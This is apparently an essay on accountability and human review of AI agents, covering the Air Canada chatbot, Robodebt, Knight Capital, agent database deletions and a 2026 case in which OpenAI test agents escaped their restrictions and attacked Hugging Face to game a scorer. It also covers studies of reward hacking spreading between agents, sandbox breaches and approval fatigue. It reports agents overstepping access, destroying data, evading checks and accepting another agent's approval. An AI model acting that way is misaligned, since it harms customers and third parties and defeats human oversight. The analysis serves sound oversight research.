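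The ruling is a limited precedent for AI agents. It concerned bad advice, while an agent may also move money or cancel a booking. More importantly, Moffatt won because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care. The airline gave no information about how its chatbot worked, and McCarthy Tétrault suggests it might have defended itself by explaining how it trained and tested the system. The airline also does not seem to have relied on any website terms that disclaimed liability for mistakes. If a better-prepared company won on those grounds, the customer would bear the cost of the company's error. Legislators could close this gap by making companies liable for such errors however careful they had been.

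On 8 October 2026, Richard Nevinson, director of technology regulation at the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, said that an agent's autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). By then, the ICO had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent testing and deployment of agents. Some agents had reportedly bypassed protections and reached outside systems, including Hugging Face's (DIGIT, 2026, *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers*).

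Nevinson was describing only how the regulator reads existing data protection law. The same day, the ICO published a 37-page call for evidence on agents, with accountability as one of its six themes. The document is not binding, but *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the answers will feed into a statutory code, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law. The regulator's January report had already rejected the kind of argument Air Canada made, stating that agents "are not and should not be considered as legal entities", even if organisations try to blame them for errors.

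### Blaming the person with the pen

Organisations can also make the opposite mistake and blame a person for a decision she hardly controlled. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied high-profile accidents in automated systems, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of an Air France airliner in 2009, and how the media covered them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a summary of Elish's comparison by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers. People may create one deliberately or by accident.

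Bonderud describes a less clear-cut case, in which a Tesla in "full self-driving" mode killed a motorcyclist in April 2024. The driver, who was supposed to be supervising, admitted looking at a phone, and police arrested the driver on charges of vehicular homicide. Some of the blame is fair, because the driver had a clear duty to watch the road and could have done so. But the car's software also failed to detect the motorcyclist, and arresting the driver does not improve the software.

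The same thing can happen in an office. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to decide which claims to refuse. Its managers, worried about accountability, make an officer sign every refusal. She receives 300 a day, which gives her 90 seconds for each in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, and she must write a justification whenever she disagrees. Before the change, a claimant who wrongly lost her income would have complained about the system, and the managers who bought it and set its thresholds would have had to defend it. Now they can reply that a trained officer approved the refusal, and the supplier can add that its software only makes recommendations. The officer is left to answer for the refusal, though she has less power than any of them to fix the problem.

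The signature also affects what the office learns from its mistakes. If the records show a human error, the managers may send the officer on a training course and leave the system as it is. Her signature may also affect whether the law treats the refusal as automated. Bonderud quotes the consultant Guy Pearce's warning that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability". Accountability in the benefits office was fairly concentrated before the managers divided it.

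An officer with enough time, access to the full file and freedom to disagree can still reasonably answer for what she signs. The managers would still have to answer for the system itself, including how many cases they give her. But Matthias points out that such checking is sometimes impossible. His example is software that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. He adds in a footnote that if every machine could have an expert to control it, nobody would need the machine. This goes too far as a general claim, because checking a diagnosis can be quicker than making one, and an expert might check only the doubtful cases. The benefits office, by contrast, has an officer who could check the refusals, but careful checking would use some of the staff time that the AI was meant to save, so the managers will be tempted to rush her.

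### Paying and explaining

Accountability includes liability, which means that someone must compensate for a harm or put it right, and answerability, which means that someone can give reasons for a decision and has the authority to change it. Moffatt eventually got the money, but answerability was poor even though Air Canada's staff were involved. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund, and Moffatt waited another year for the tribunal's order.

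Full autonomy leaves liability mostly intact, because the law can place it on whoever runs the system. In practice, though, a claimant may get nothing if the firm is bankrupt, and may struggle to prove carelessness if nobody recorded what the agent did.

Answerability is easier to lose. When a caseworker refuses a housing application, the council has someone who has read the file and can explain the refusal. When AI refuses it, the council has no such person unless it finds one afterwards. It can do this by keeping a record of the information the system used and the steps it took, and by giving an officer the power to decide the case again. Asking the AI to explain the refusal is less reliable, because a language model, like a person, can produce a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with the result. This matters less when an officer makes a fresh decision, because she explains her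 own judgement instead of guessing at the system's reasons.

This need not take much staff time. Suppose the system decides 10,000 applications a month and 1% of applicants object. At half an hour per case, the council needs 50 hours of staff time to reopen them, compared with 5,000 hours to decide every application by hand. But reopening cases helps only people who object, and only if the decision can still be undone. If someone sleeps in a car for three months before an officer corrects the error, the correction comes too late to spare them those months.

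Records matter for liability too. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* explains that accountability in data protection law requires organisations to comply and to be able to show that they do. Some of the regulator's October questions cover the technical means of doing this, such as logs that reveal tampering and six-part identifiers for agents (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). Without identifiers, a firm that runs hundreds of agents may be unable to tell which one changed a customer's record.

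Some designs make decisions harder to explain. The ICO notes that splitting a job among several specialised agents may improve accuracy but can obscure what data the system used and where it made the decision. The regulator also doubts whether organisations will be able to monitor a growing number of agents, and suggests they may need other agents to supervise them. The council would then have to explain the supervising agents' decisions as well. An organisation that wants to remain answerable may therefore have to choose a simpler system, even if it is slightly less accurate.

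### Are people owed a human decision?

Suppose the council pays for its AI's mistakes, keeps excellent records and reopens any case on request. Some applicants would still object to a machine deciding whether they have a home. They might think it demeaning even if the machine makes fewer mistakes than the officers did.

The usual argument for this view appeals to dignity. Anyone who exercises power over a person owes her some attention. She should be able to put her case to somebody who understands what it means to lose a home and who might make an exception. A machine can process the same facts, but it does not recognise her as a person. On this argument, deciding her case without such a hearing wrongs her even if the decision is accurate, just as a court wrongs a defendant by refusing to hear him even if its verdict is correct.

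But a human decision does not guarantee attention, and the officer with 90 seconds per case gives claimants very little. Insisting on human decisions can also harm the people it is meant to respect. If officers get 10% of 10,000 claims wrong and AI gets 4% wrong, keeping the officers means 600 more wrong decisions. Many of those people would probably prefer a correct decision from a machine, and dignity is a poor reason to deny them one.

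Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considers several possible grounds for a right to a human decision in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons. He finds that none of them justifies a general right, and argues that people should usually have a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. In statistics, a system is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur, so about 70% of the claims it rates as 70% likely to be valid should turn out to be valid.

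Calibration in that narrow sense is not enough. If 30% of all claims are valid, a system that rates every claim at 30% is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell valid claims from invalid ones. A system can also be calibrated overall while underrating claims from one group and overrating those from another. A useful right would therefore have to cover how well the system distinguishes between claims and how it performs for different groups. Even that right would protect claimants only as a population, so someone whose valid claim was wrongly rejected would still need a way to object.

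Huq's proposal works best for frequent decisions whose outcomes somebody can later check. A bank learns whether its borrowers repaid, and a tax office can audit a sample of the returns its software flagged. In these cases people mainly want the right result, and a human decision adds little if it is less accurate. The dignity argument is stronger where a decision condemns someone or depends on mercy, as with a prison sentence, a dismissal for misconduct or the removal of a child from her parents. Nobody can later measure whether a judge was right to be lenient, so there is no outcome to calibrate a machine against. A sentence is also partly a way for a community to hold one of its members to account, which a machine cannot do on its behalf.

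Disability claims have features of both. Medical records may settle some, but others depend on how far an official believes a claimant's account of her pain. A benefits office could let AI approve claims alone, since few people feel demeaned when a machine grants their request, and have an officer hear anyone the AI would refuse. The office would still need to check whose claims the AI approves, because everyone else has to wait for the officer.

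## What goes wrong when AI acts and nobody checks?

Published accounts of failures show how unchecked automation goes wrong, but not how often, because companies rarely report that a system worked and some don't disclose failures. The accounts are still useful because they help identify the causes of failures, and different causes call for different checks. Two of the best-documented cases involved programs that followed fixed rules, not modern AI.

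### A fault that ran for 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American financial firm, used an automated router to send its customers' share orders to the market. The SEC, the US financial regulator, found that the router malfunctioned on 1 August 2012 and, while handling 212 small customer orders, sent out millions of orders of its own, which led to more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. By the time Knight stopped it, the firm held about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back. Knight lost over $460 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that this brought the firm close to bankruptcy.

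A simple automatic check could have caught the fault. According to Finance Magnates, a trade news site, the SEC faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight had a tool for monitoring risk, but it was not linked to order entry, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a case summary for law students. Orders therefore kept going out after the firm had passed its own capital limits, while technicians looked for the cause.

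Staff also had a warning. The SEC found that an internal system sent 97 emails before the market opened that mentioned the router and identified an error, and that nobody acted on them that day. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and none of the people who received them had the job of responding.

An AI agent that makes payments or changes records can also act faster than staff can work out what is wrong. They may need longer than staff did at Knight, where a software update had failed, because a language model can behave oddly without any faulty line of code for an engineer to find. Firms therefore need a way to stop an agent before they understand the problem.

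### One wrong rule, 400,000 people

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It began in 2015 and covered payments going back to 2010–11. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging" and that the way it used this method was neither accurate nor lawful.

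Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging spreads her earnings evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. She appears to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, so the calculation produces a debt she doesn't owe. The method is accurate for people with steady earnings, but many people who claim benefits have irregular ones.

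The government demanded money from people without first checking what they had actually earned in each fortnight. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or around A$4,300 each, according to Mortgage Business. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts that relied on averaging, and the prime minister apologised, according to an overview by APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator, but this did not undo the distress. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese quotes the commission's verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

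Knight stopped its router within the hour, but Robodebt ran for more than four years. One likely reason is that Knight's errors cost Knight money, while Robodebt's errors appeared in the government's accounts as money recovered. Each household saw only its own letter and could not tell that thousands of others had received similar demands. When an organisation's AI wrongly refuses benefits or refunds, the errors also look like savings until somebody adds up the complaints.

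AI could repeat this failure, because an office that uses one model for every claim exposes every claim to that model's faults. Averaging treated everyone alike, so an auditor who understood the rule could find all the affected cases. But a language model may refuse one claim and approve a nearly identical one, which makes the pattern harder to find and the victims harder to compensate. A more accurate model would not necessarily have helped in Australia, because the mistake was in the policy, and a system that followed it perfectly would have carried out the same mistake.

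### Agents that go beyond the task

AI agents may choose a drastic way to do something small, a danger that fixed programs mostly lack. In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a firm that supplies software to rental businesses. This was the live database that its customers depended on. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It deleted the data and the backups with a single command to Railway, the firm's cloud provider. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours and halted business for some of PocketOS's customers.

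Much of this account comes from the firm's founder, Jer Crane, who had an interest in blaming his suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that he blamed Railway as well as the model, because Railway's system wiped the backups along with the database. The loss at first looked permanent, but Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, and extended its existing policy of waiting 48 hours before a deletion takes effect, according to Tom's Hardware. Such a delay is a useful check because it gives staff two days to notice a mistaken deletion without requiring anyone to approve deletions in advance.

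In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a production database. In December 2025, Amazon engineers asked Kiro, the company's coding agent, to fix a minor bug in a tool that shows customers their cloud costs. Kiro deleted and rebuilt the tool's environment, causing a 13-hour outage that mostly affected users in parts of mainland China, according to Neowin's *Internal AI bot caused AWS outages, Amazon says its employees' fault*, which draws on Financial Times reporting.

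Amazon called this human error. In a statement quoted by Capacity, a trade publication, the company said that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, and that users choose which actions it can take. Amazon sells Kiro, so it would rather blame the engineers than the product. But both explanations can be true, since a person can give an agent too much access and the agent can then use it to do something nobody wanted. Amazon changed the rules for its staff, requiring a second employee to review access to production systems.

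A case from October 2026 suggests that the risk extends beyond software firms. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* describes the loss of hundreds of days of production work on *The Challenge*. The broadcaster postponed the premiere. Little is publicly known about the agent's permissions, so the incident is weak evidence about which check was missing.

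### Seven hundred agents and one break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. It meant each agent to work alone, without internet access, but the agents got around both restrictions. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell and colleagues had argued for a ban on fully autonomous agents the year before. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out at OpenAI's offices.

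Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They soon found another way to produce the expected answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check their method. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The scorer did not check their method, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

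Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials for its services, but no sign of tampering with the models it hosts for the public. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and called in forensic specialists. It later said the agents had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents could have done far more damage with the access they gained.

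OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests, where they might have stopped the attack. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring since July. OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent posting messages and reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security leaders who handled the crash did not know how significant the messages were, and the tests resumed after repairs.

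The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes what followed. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. OpenAI did not find out that its agents were responsible until 20 July. The attack had died down long before then because many of the agents' runs had ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Other agents had meanwhile gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

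Relying on agents to ask before doing something risky can fail if they accept approval from one another. In one case, an agent's reasoning described an action against Hugging Face as unauthorised, and the agent paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and carried on. Some agents refused to take part, but the others continued without them.

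METR's evidence has limits. OpenAI supplied the data, set the dates the investigators could examine and had the right to redact confidential material, although METR says it knows of no important redaction that its report doesn't mention. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". The test conditions were also unusual. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise computer systems in this test can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often a refund agent would attack another company, but much stronger evidence that a leading developer can lose track of its own agents for more than a week.

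California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November 2026. He alleges that the company misled the public about safety and that its practices are a public nuisance, and he wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from those practices. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports the company's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified. According to the complaint, as reported by Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27. If that is true, counts of AI failures based on public disclosures may be too low. No court has ruled on the allegations.

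### Can one agent's cheating spread to others?

The agents at OpenAI influenced one another, but an investigation after the fact can't show how much that mattered. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this directly in 17 preregistered experiments. Agents in these experiments received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Their instructions forbade them to write code just to satisfy a test, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task properly. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

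Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid reports 20,111 agents but counts each agent once per round, so the number of separate agents is nearer 12,000.

The acceptance label explains part of this effect. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%. But for many agents, seeing how the cheat worked was enough. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheats in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before the record marked the cheat as accepted. After one such warning, 20% of agents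 cheated, compared with 82% when it came later.

Suppose the shop from the kettle example runs 50 agents that share a log of closed cases. One starts marking difficult complaints as "resolved" without contacting the customer, and the dashboard counts these as successes. If Vaid's findings apply, the other agents may soon do the same, although each behaved well when the shop tested it alone. To catch this, the shop would have to test the agents together and check a sample of closed cases with customers.

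It isn't certain that these results apply more widely. Every task was a programming problem with a broken test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. About four-fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but no agent cheated on the second.

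### How often do current models overstep?

Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox to test how often they would reach beyond the limits set for them. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026).

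That is a large improvement, but 3.1% is not a forecast for ordinary work. Anthropic weakened the sandbox on purpose, and most office tasks give an agent less opportunity to overstep, so the rate in a well-secured firm could be far lower. It could also be higher than 3.1% if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, as Mythos 5.2 often did. Even at 3.1%, a firm that ran 10,000 tasks like those in the test would expect about 310 breaches.

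METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report gives a second reason for caution. Anthropic had judged that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend). METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of safeguards or training. METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is right, more capable models could be more dangerous even if they are no more prone to misbehave. The review concerned catastrophic harm, but a model too limited to cause that can still delete a customer's database.

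### How errors add up

A simple formula helps to compare an automated system with a person:

harm = error rate × decisions per hour × hours until noticed × loss per error

Suppose an AI system handles 10,000 refunds an hour and gets 1% of them wrong. If nobody notices the fault for three hours, it makes 300 errors. A clerk who handles ten refunds an hour and gets 3% wrong makes an average of 0.9 errors in the same time. At £40 an error, the system's errors cost the shop £12,000 and the clerk's cost £36, even though the clerk is three times as likely to get any given refund wrong.

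The comparison is unfair because the AI did a thousand times as much work. A thousand clerks with the same 3% error rate would have made 900 errors. If mistakes are scattered and nobody can prevent them, the shop should prefer the AI. The clerks have the advantage when something new goes wrong, such as a software update that makes the system pay every claim twice. A thousand clerks are unlikely to all start making the same mistake at once, and if they did, some of them would probably question it.

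The time it takes someone to notice a fault can vary far more than the error rate, which gets most of the attention when firms choose a system. Robodebt ran about 50,000 times as long as Knight's fault. In the refund example, halving the error rate would save the shop £6,000, while noticing the fault after 15 minutes would save £11,000. Limiting the system to 500 refunds an hour would save £11,400, but most customers would have to wait. Firms should also count the time it takes to stop the system, because Knight's orders continued while its technicians were looking for the fault.

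Knight lost only about $115 per trade on average, but it made 4 million trades. The PocketOS deletion was a single error that took nine seconds. A limit on decisions per hour would not have helped there, and noticing quickly would have helped only if the firm could still recover the data. The formula also leaves out harms that total losses don't capture. It treats a £4,000 loss to one person the same as £40 losses to a hundred people, even though the one person may also lose her home.

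### Would a human approver have stopped these failures?

The PocketOS incident is the clearest case for requiring human approval. It involved one drastic action, and an engineer asked to confirm the deletion of the live database would very probably have refused. But the approval prompt would have needed a plain description of what was about to happen, including to the backups. An engineer who saw only a technical command might have approved it, especially after approving fifty harmless ones that morning. Someone asked whether Kiro should delete and rebuild an entire environment to fix a minor bug would probably have refused too.

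But people also pass on an AI system's mistakes. In March 2026 Amazon investigated a series of outages on its shopping site. According to Fortune (2026), the company said that only one involved AI tools, and that its cause was "an engineer following inaccurate advice" which an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The Financial Times had seen an internal document, prepared for a meeting, that listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a wider pattern of incidents. Amazon removed that reference before the meeting. Even on Amazon's account, a human in the loop did not prevent the failure. The engineer had no reason to doubt the advice without checking the wiki's age.

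Requiring human approval at the usual point, before customer orders were processed, would not have helped at Knight. The 212 customer orders were genuine, so an employee would have approved them all, and the router would still have sent millions more. Employees could not have approved the trades themselves, because 4 million approvals at one a second would take 46 days without a break. People could have intervened usefully earlier, when staff put the new software into service or when the 97 emails arrived. After that, only an automatic limit could have stopped the trading in time.

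Whether human approval would have prevented Robodebt's errors depends on what the approver could see. An officer who checked only the averaging arithmetic would have approved unlawful debts, while one who had the person's payslips could have caught many of the false ones. At an hour for each of 400,000 people, checking payslips would have taken roughly 240 full-time staff for a year, a modest expense compared with the A$1.73 billion in debts that the government later had to cancel or repay. Even then, the officers would have been correcting the results of a rule that nobody should have adopted, and someone with authority over the policy would still have needed to withdraw it.

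The break-in at Hugging Face is the hardest case for human approval, because the agents never asked anyone for it. An approval prompt works only if the agent has no other way to act, and these agents had found several. A person could still have stopped the tests in May or early July by connecting the warnings. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It ultimately wants software to shut down the worst cases without waiting for a person. A rule requiring human approval for every important action would need an exception for such shutdowns.

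## Does human review make AI decisions safer?

Most proposals to restrict autonomous AI require a person to approve what the system does. This requirement helps only if the person notices the rare request they should refuse.

### How approval becomes a habit

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. In a summary of the research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias causes errors of commission, when someone follows bad advice, and errors of omission, when someone overlooks a problem because the machine did not point it out. A related problem is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as requests for permission pile up.

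Suppose a coding agent asks an engineer for permission 100 times a day, and one request in 1,000 would do serious damage. She will see a dangerous request about once every two working weeks. Thinking about each request for a minute would take 100 minutes a day, or nearly 17 hours for every dangerous request. Approving a request lets the work continue, while refusing means she has to work out what the agent should do instead, with the same deadline. After a few days of harmless requests, she approves them almost as soon as they appear, including the dangerous one when it arrives.

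A reviewer who reads less is responding reasonably to the odds she has experienced, so telling her to pay more attention is unlikely to help for long. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource, and compares a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred. Every routine request uses up attention that the dangerous one will need, so the second system may be less safe, even though most people would call it safer.

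Many requests are also hard to understand. A request to run a script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files.

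Approving can be the safer choice for the reviewer's career as well. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied American bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in only some cases. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 40% in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to judges risking less from a mistake if an algorithm recommended it. An employee who approves what the AI proposed has a similar excuse. She may still end up in a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system she barely controlled, but that happens rarely and months later, whereas she has a queue to clear every day.

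### An experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic replaced Claude Code's default approval prompts with "auto mode" for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode a second AI system, a classifier, checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment that supported the change.

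A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ever ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If it didn't, some of the fall may reflect differences between testers who saw the prompt early and those who saw it late. Fatigue is also only part of the problem, because testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even near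 the start.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in showing that customers could do without prompts. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own projects at risk. A developer protecting her own company's database would probably be more careful, though nobody knows by how much. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

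The company also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

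This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Those who follow Anthropic's advice use manual approval for their riskiest work, so some of the extra harm there is to be expected. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode, auto mode would have more flagged sessions with serious harm (72, compared with 63 in manual mode). Anthropic does not report how often it flagged sessions in each mode.

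An independent study found that people can do much better than 13.6%. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked those seven actions 59.6% of the time. The prompts were few and written in plain language, and more than a third concerned something the user had not requested, so participants had good reason to keep reading.

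Some of the approvals in Yan's study were probably deliberate. Most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. But about a third also let it permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch.

### Why people reject plans but approve commands

In ordinary use of Claude Code, people refuse 3% of requests to take a single action but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

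Anthropic takes the low refusal rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. That may well be true, but the rate alone doesn't prove it, because a careful reviewer also approves nearly every request when nearly all of them are harmless. OpenAI's similar AI checker for its own coding agent approves around 99% of the actions it reviews, which can't be due to boredom. The experiment with a planted command is much better evidence than any refusal rate of whether reviewers are careful.

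The 39% also warrants caution, because users probably reject many harmless plans just to have the work done differently. But it does suggest that people read plans and have opinions about them. Users usually see a plan before the work starts, in ordinary language, and can judge it by what they want, which they know better than the agent does. To judge a command, they have to predict technical side effects, which they may know less about than the agent.

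This is a good reason to involve the person at the start of a task. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a mode in which Claude shows the user its whole plan to edit and approve before it acts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, also suggests that agents should confirm the goal and scope of a task before starting.

However, a plan covers only what the agent expects to do. An agent that meets an error may try something that isn't in the plan, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that agents can go beyond the task while staying within their permissions. Agents also look for workarounds after a user refuses a request. Plan approval therefore works best with separate limits on what the agent can do while carrying out the plan, and a further human check before the few irreversible actions.

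### Doctors, recruiters and judges

Much of the independent research is about people who receive advice from AI and make the decision themselves. They have a larger role than someone who clicks "approve", so they should find it easier to resist a bad suggestion.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. In these cases, physicians who thought none of the cited sources supported the AI's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 decisions, while those who thought at least one source supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23.

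The numbers are small, and the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have come from harder questions. Still, these physicians had looked at the evidence, which most approvers don't do. They had difficulty because the AI system had selected that evidence. A benefits officer who checks a refusal by reading the AI's summary of the file has the same problem.

Neither training nor experience removes the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who received ChatGPT's unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes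 an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were always correct, as a new office system's might be in its first few weeks. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

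Extra time may help reviewers less than hoped. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in about 7% of assessments, with or without time pressure, though their errors were larger when they had to hurry. The 7% is less reassuring than it looks next to the radiologists' results, because it is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong to begin with.

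In hiring, AI advice can introduce a bias that reviewers do not show without it. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 people four minutes at a time to choose three candidates from five CVs. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90% of the time. Participants were free to disagree, but some followed biased recommendations even though they thought the recommendations were poor.

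Professionals show a similar pattern. In EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one programmed to be fair. The study had 1,411 participants, according to the European Commission. In interviews, many put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so some may have noticed the discrimination and accepted it.

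Judges disagree with algorithms more readily, but most make worse decisions when they do. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of the bail judges studied were less accurate than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. These judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events. A court could measure how accurate each judge's overrides are and give more weight to those of the more accurate judges.

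### Does adding a person improve the result?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. Most experiments involved older kinds of AI. However, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since found the same pattern with generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, an analysis that AI agents carry out and keep up to date.

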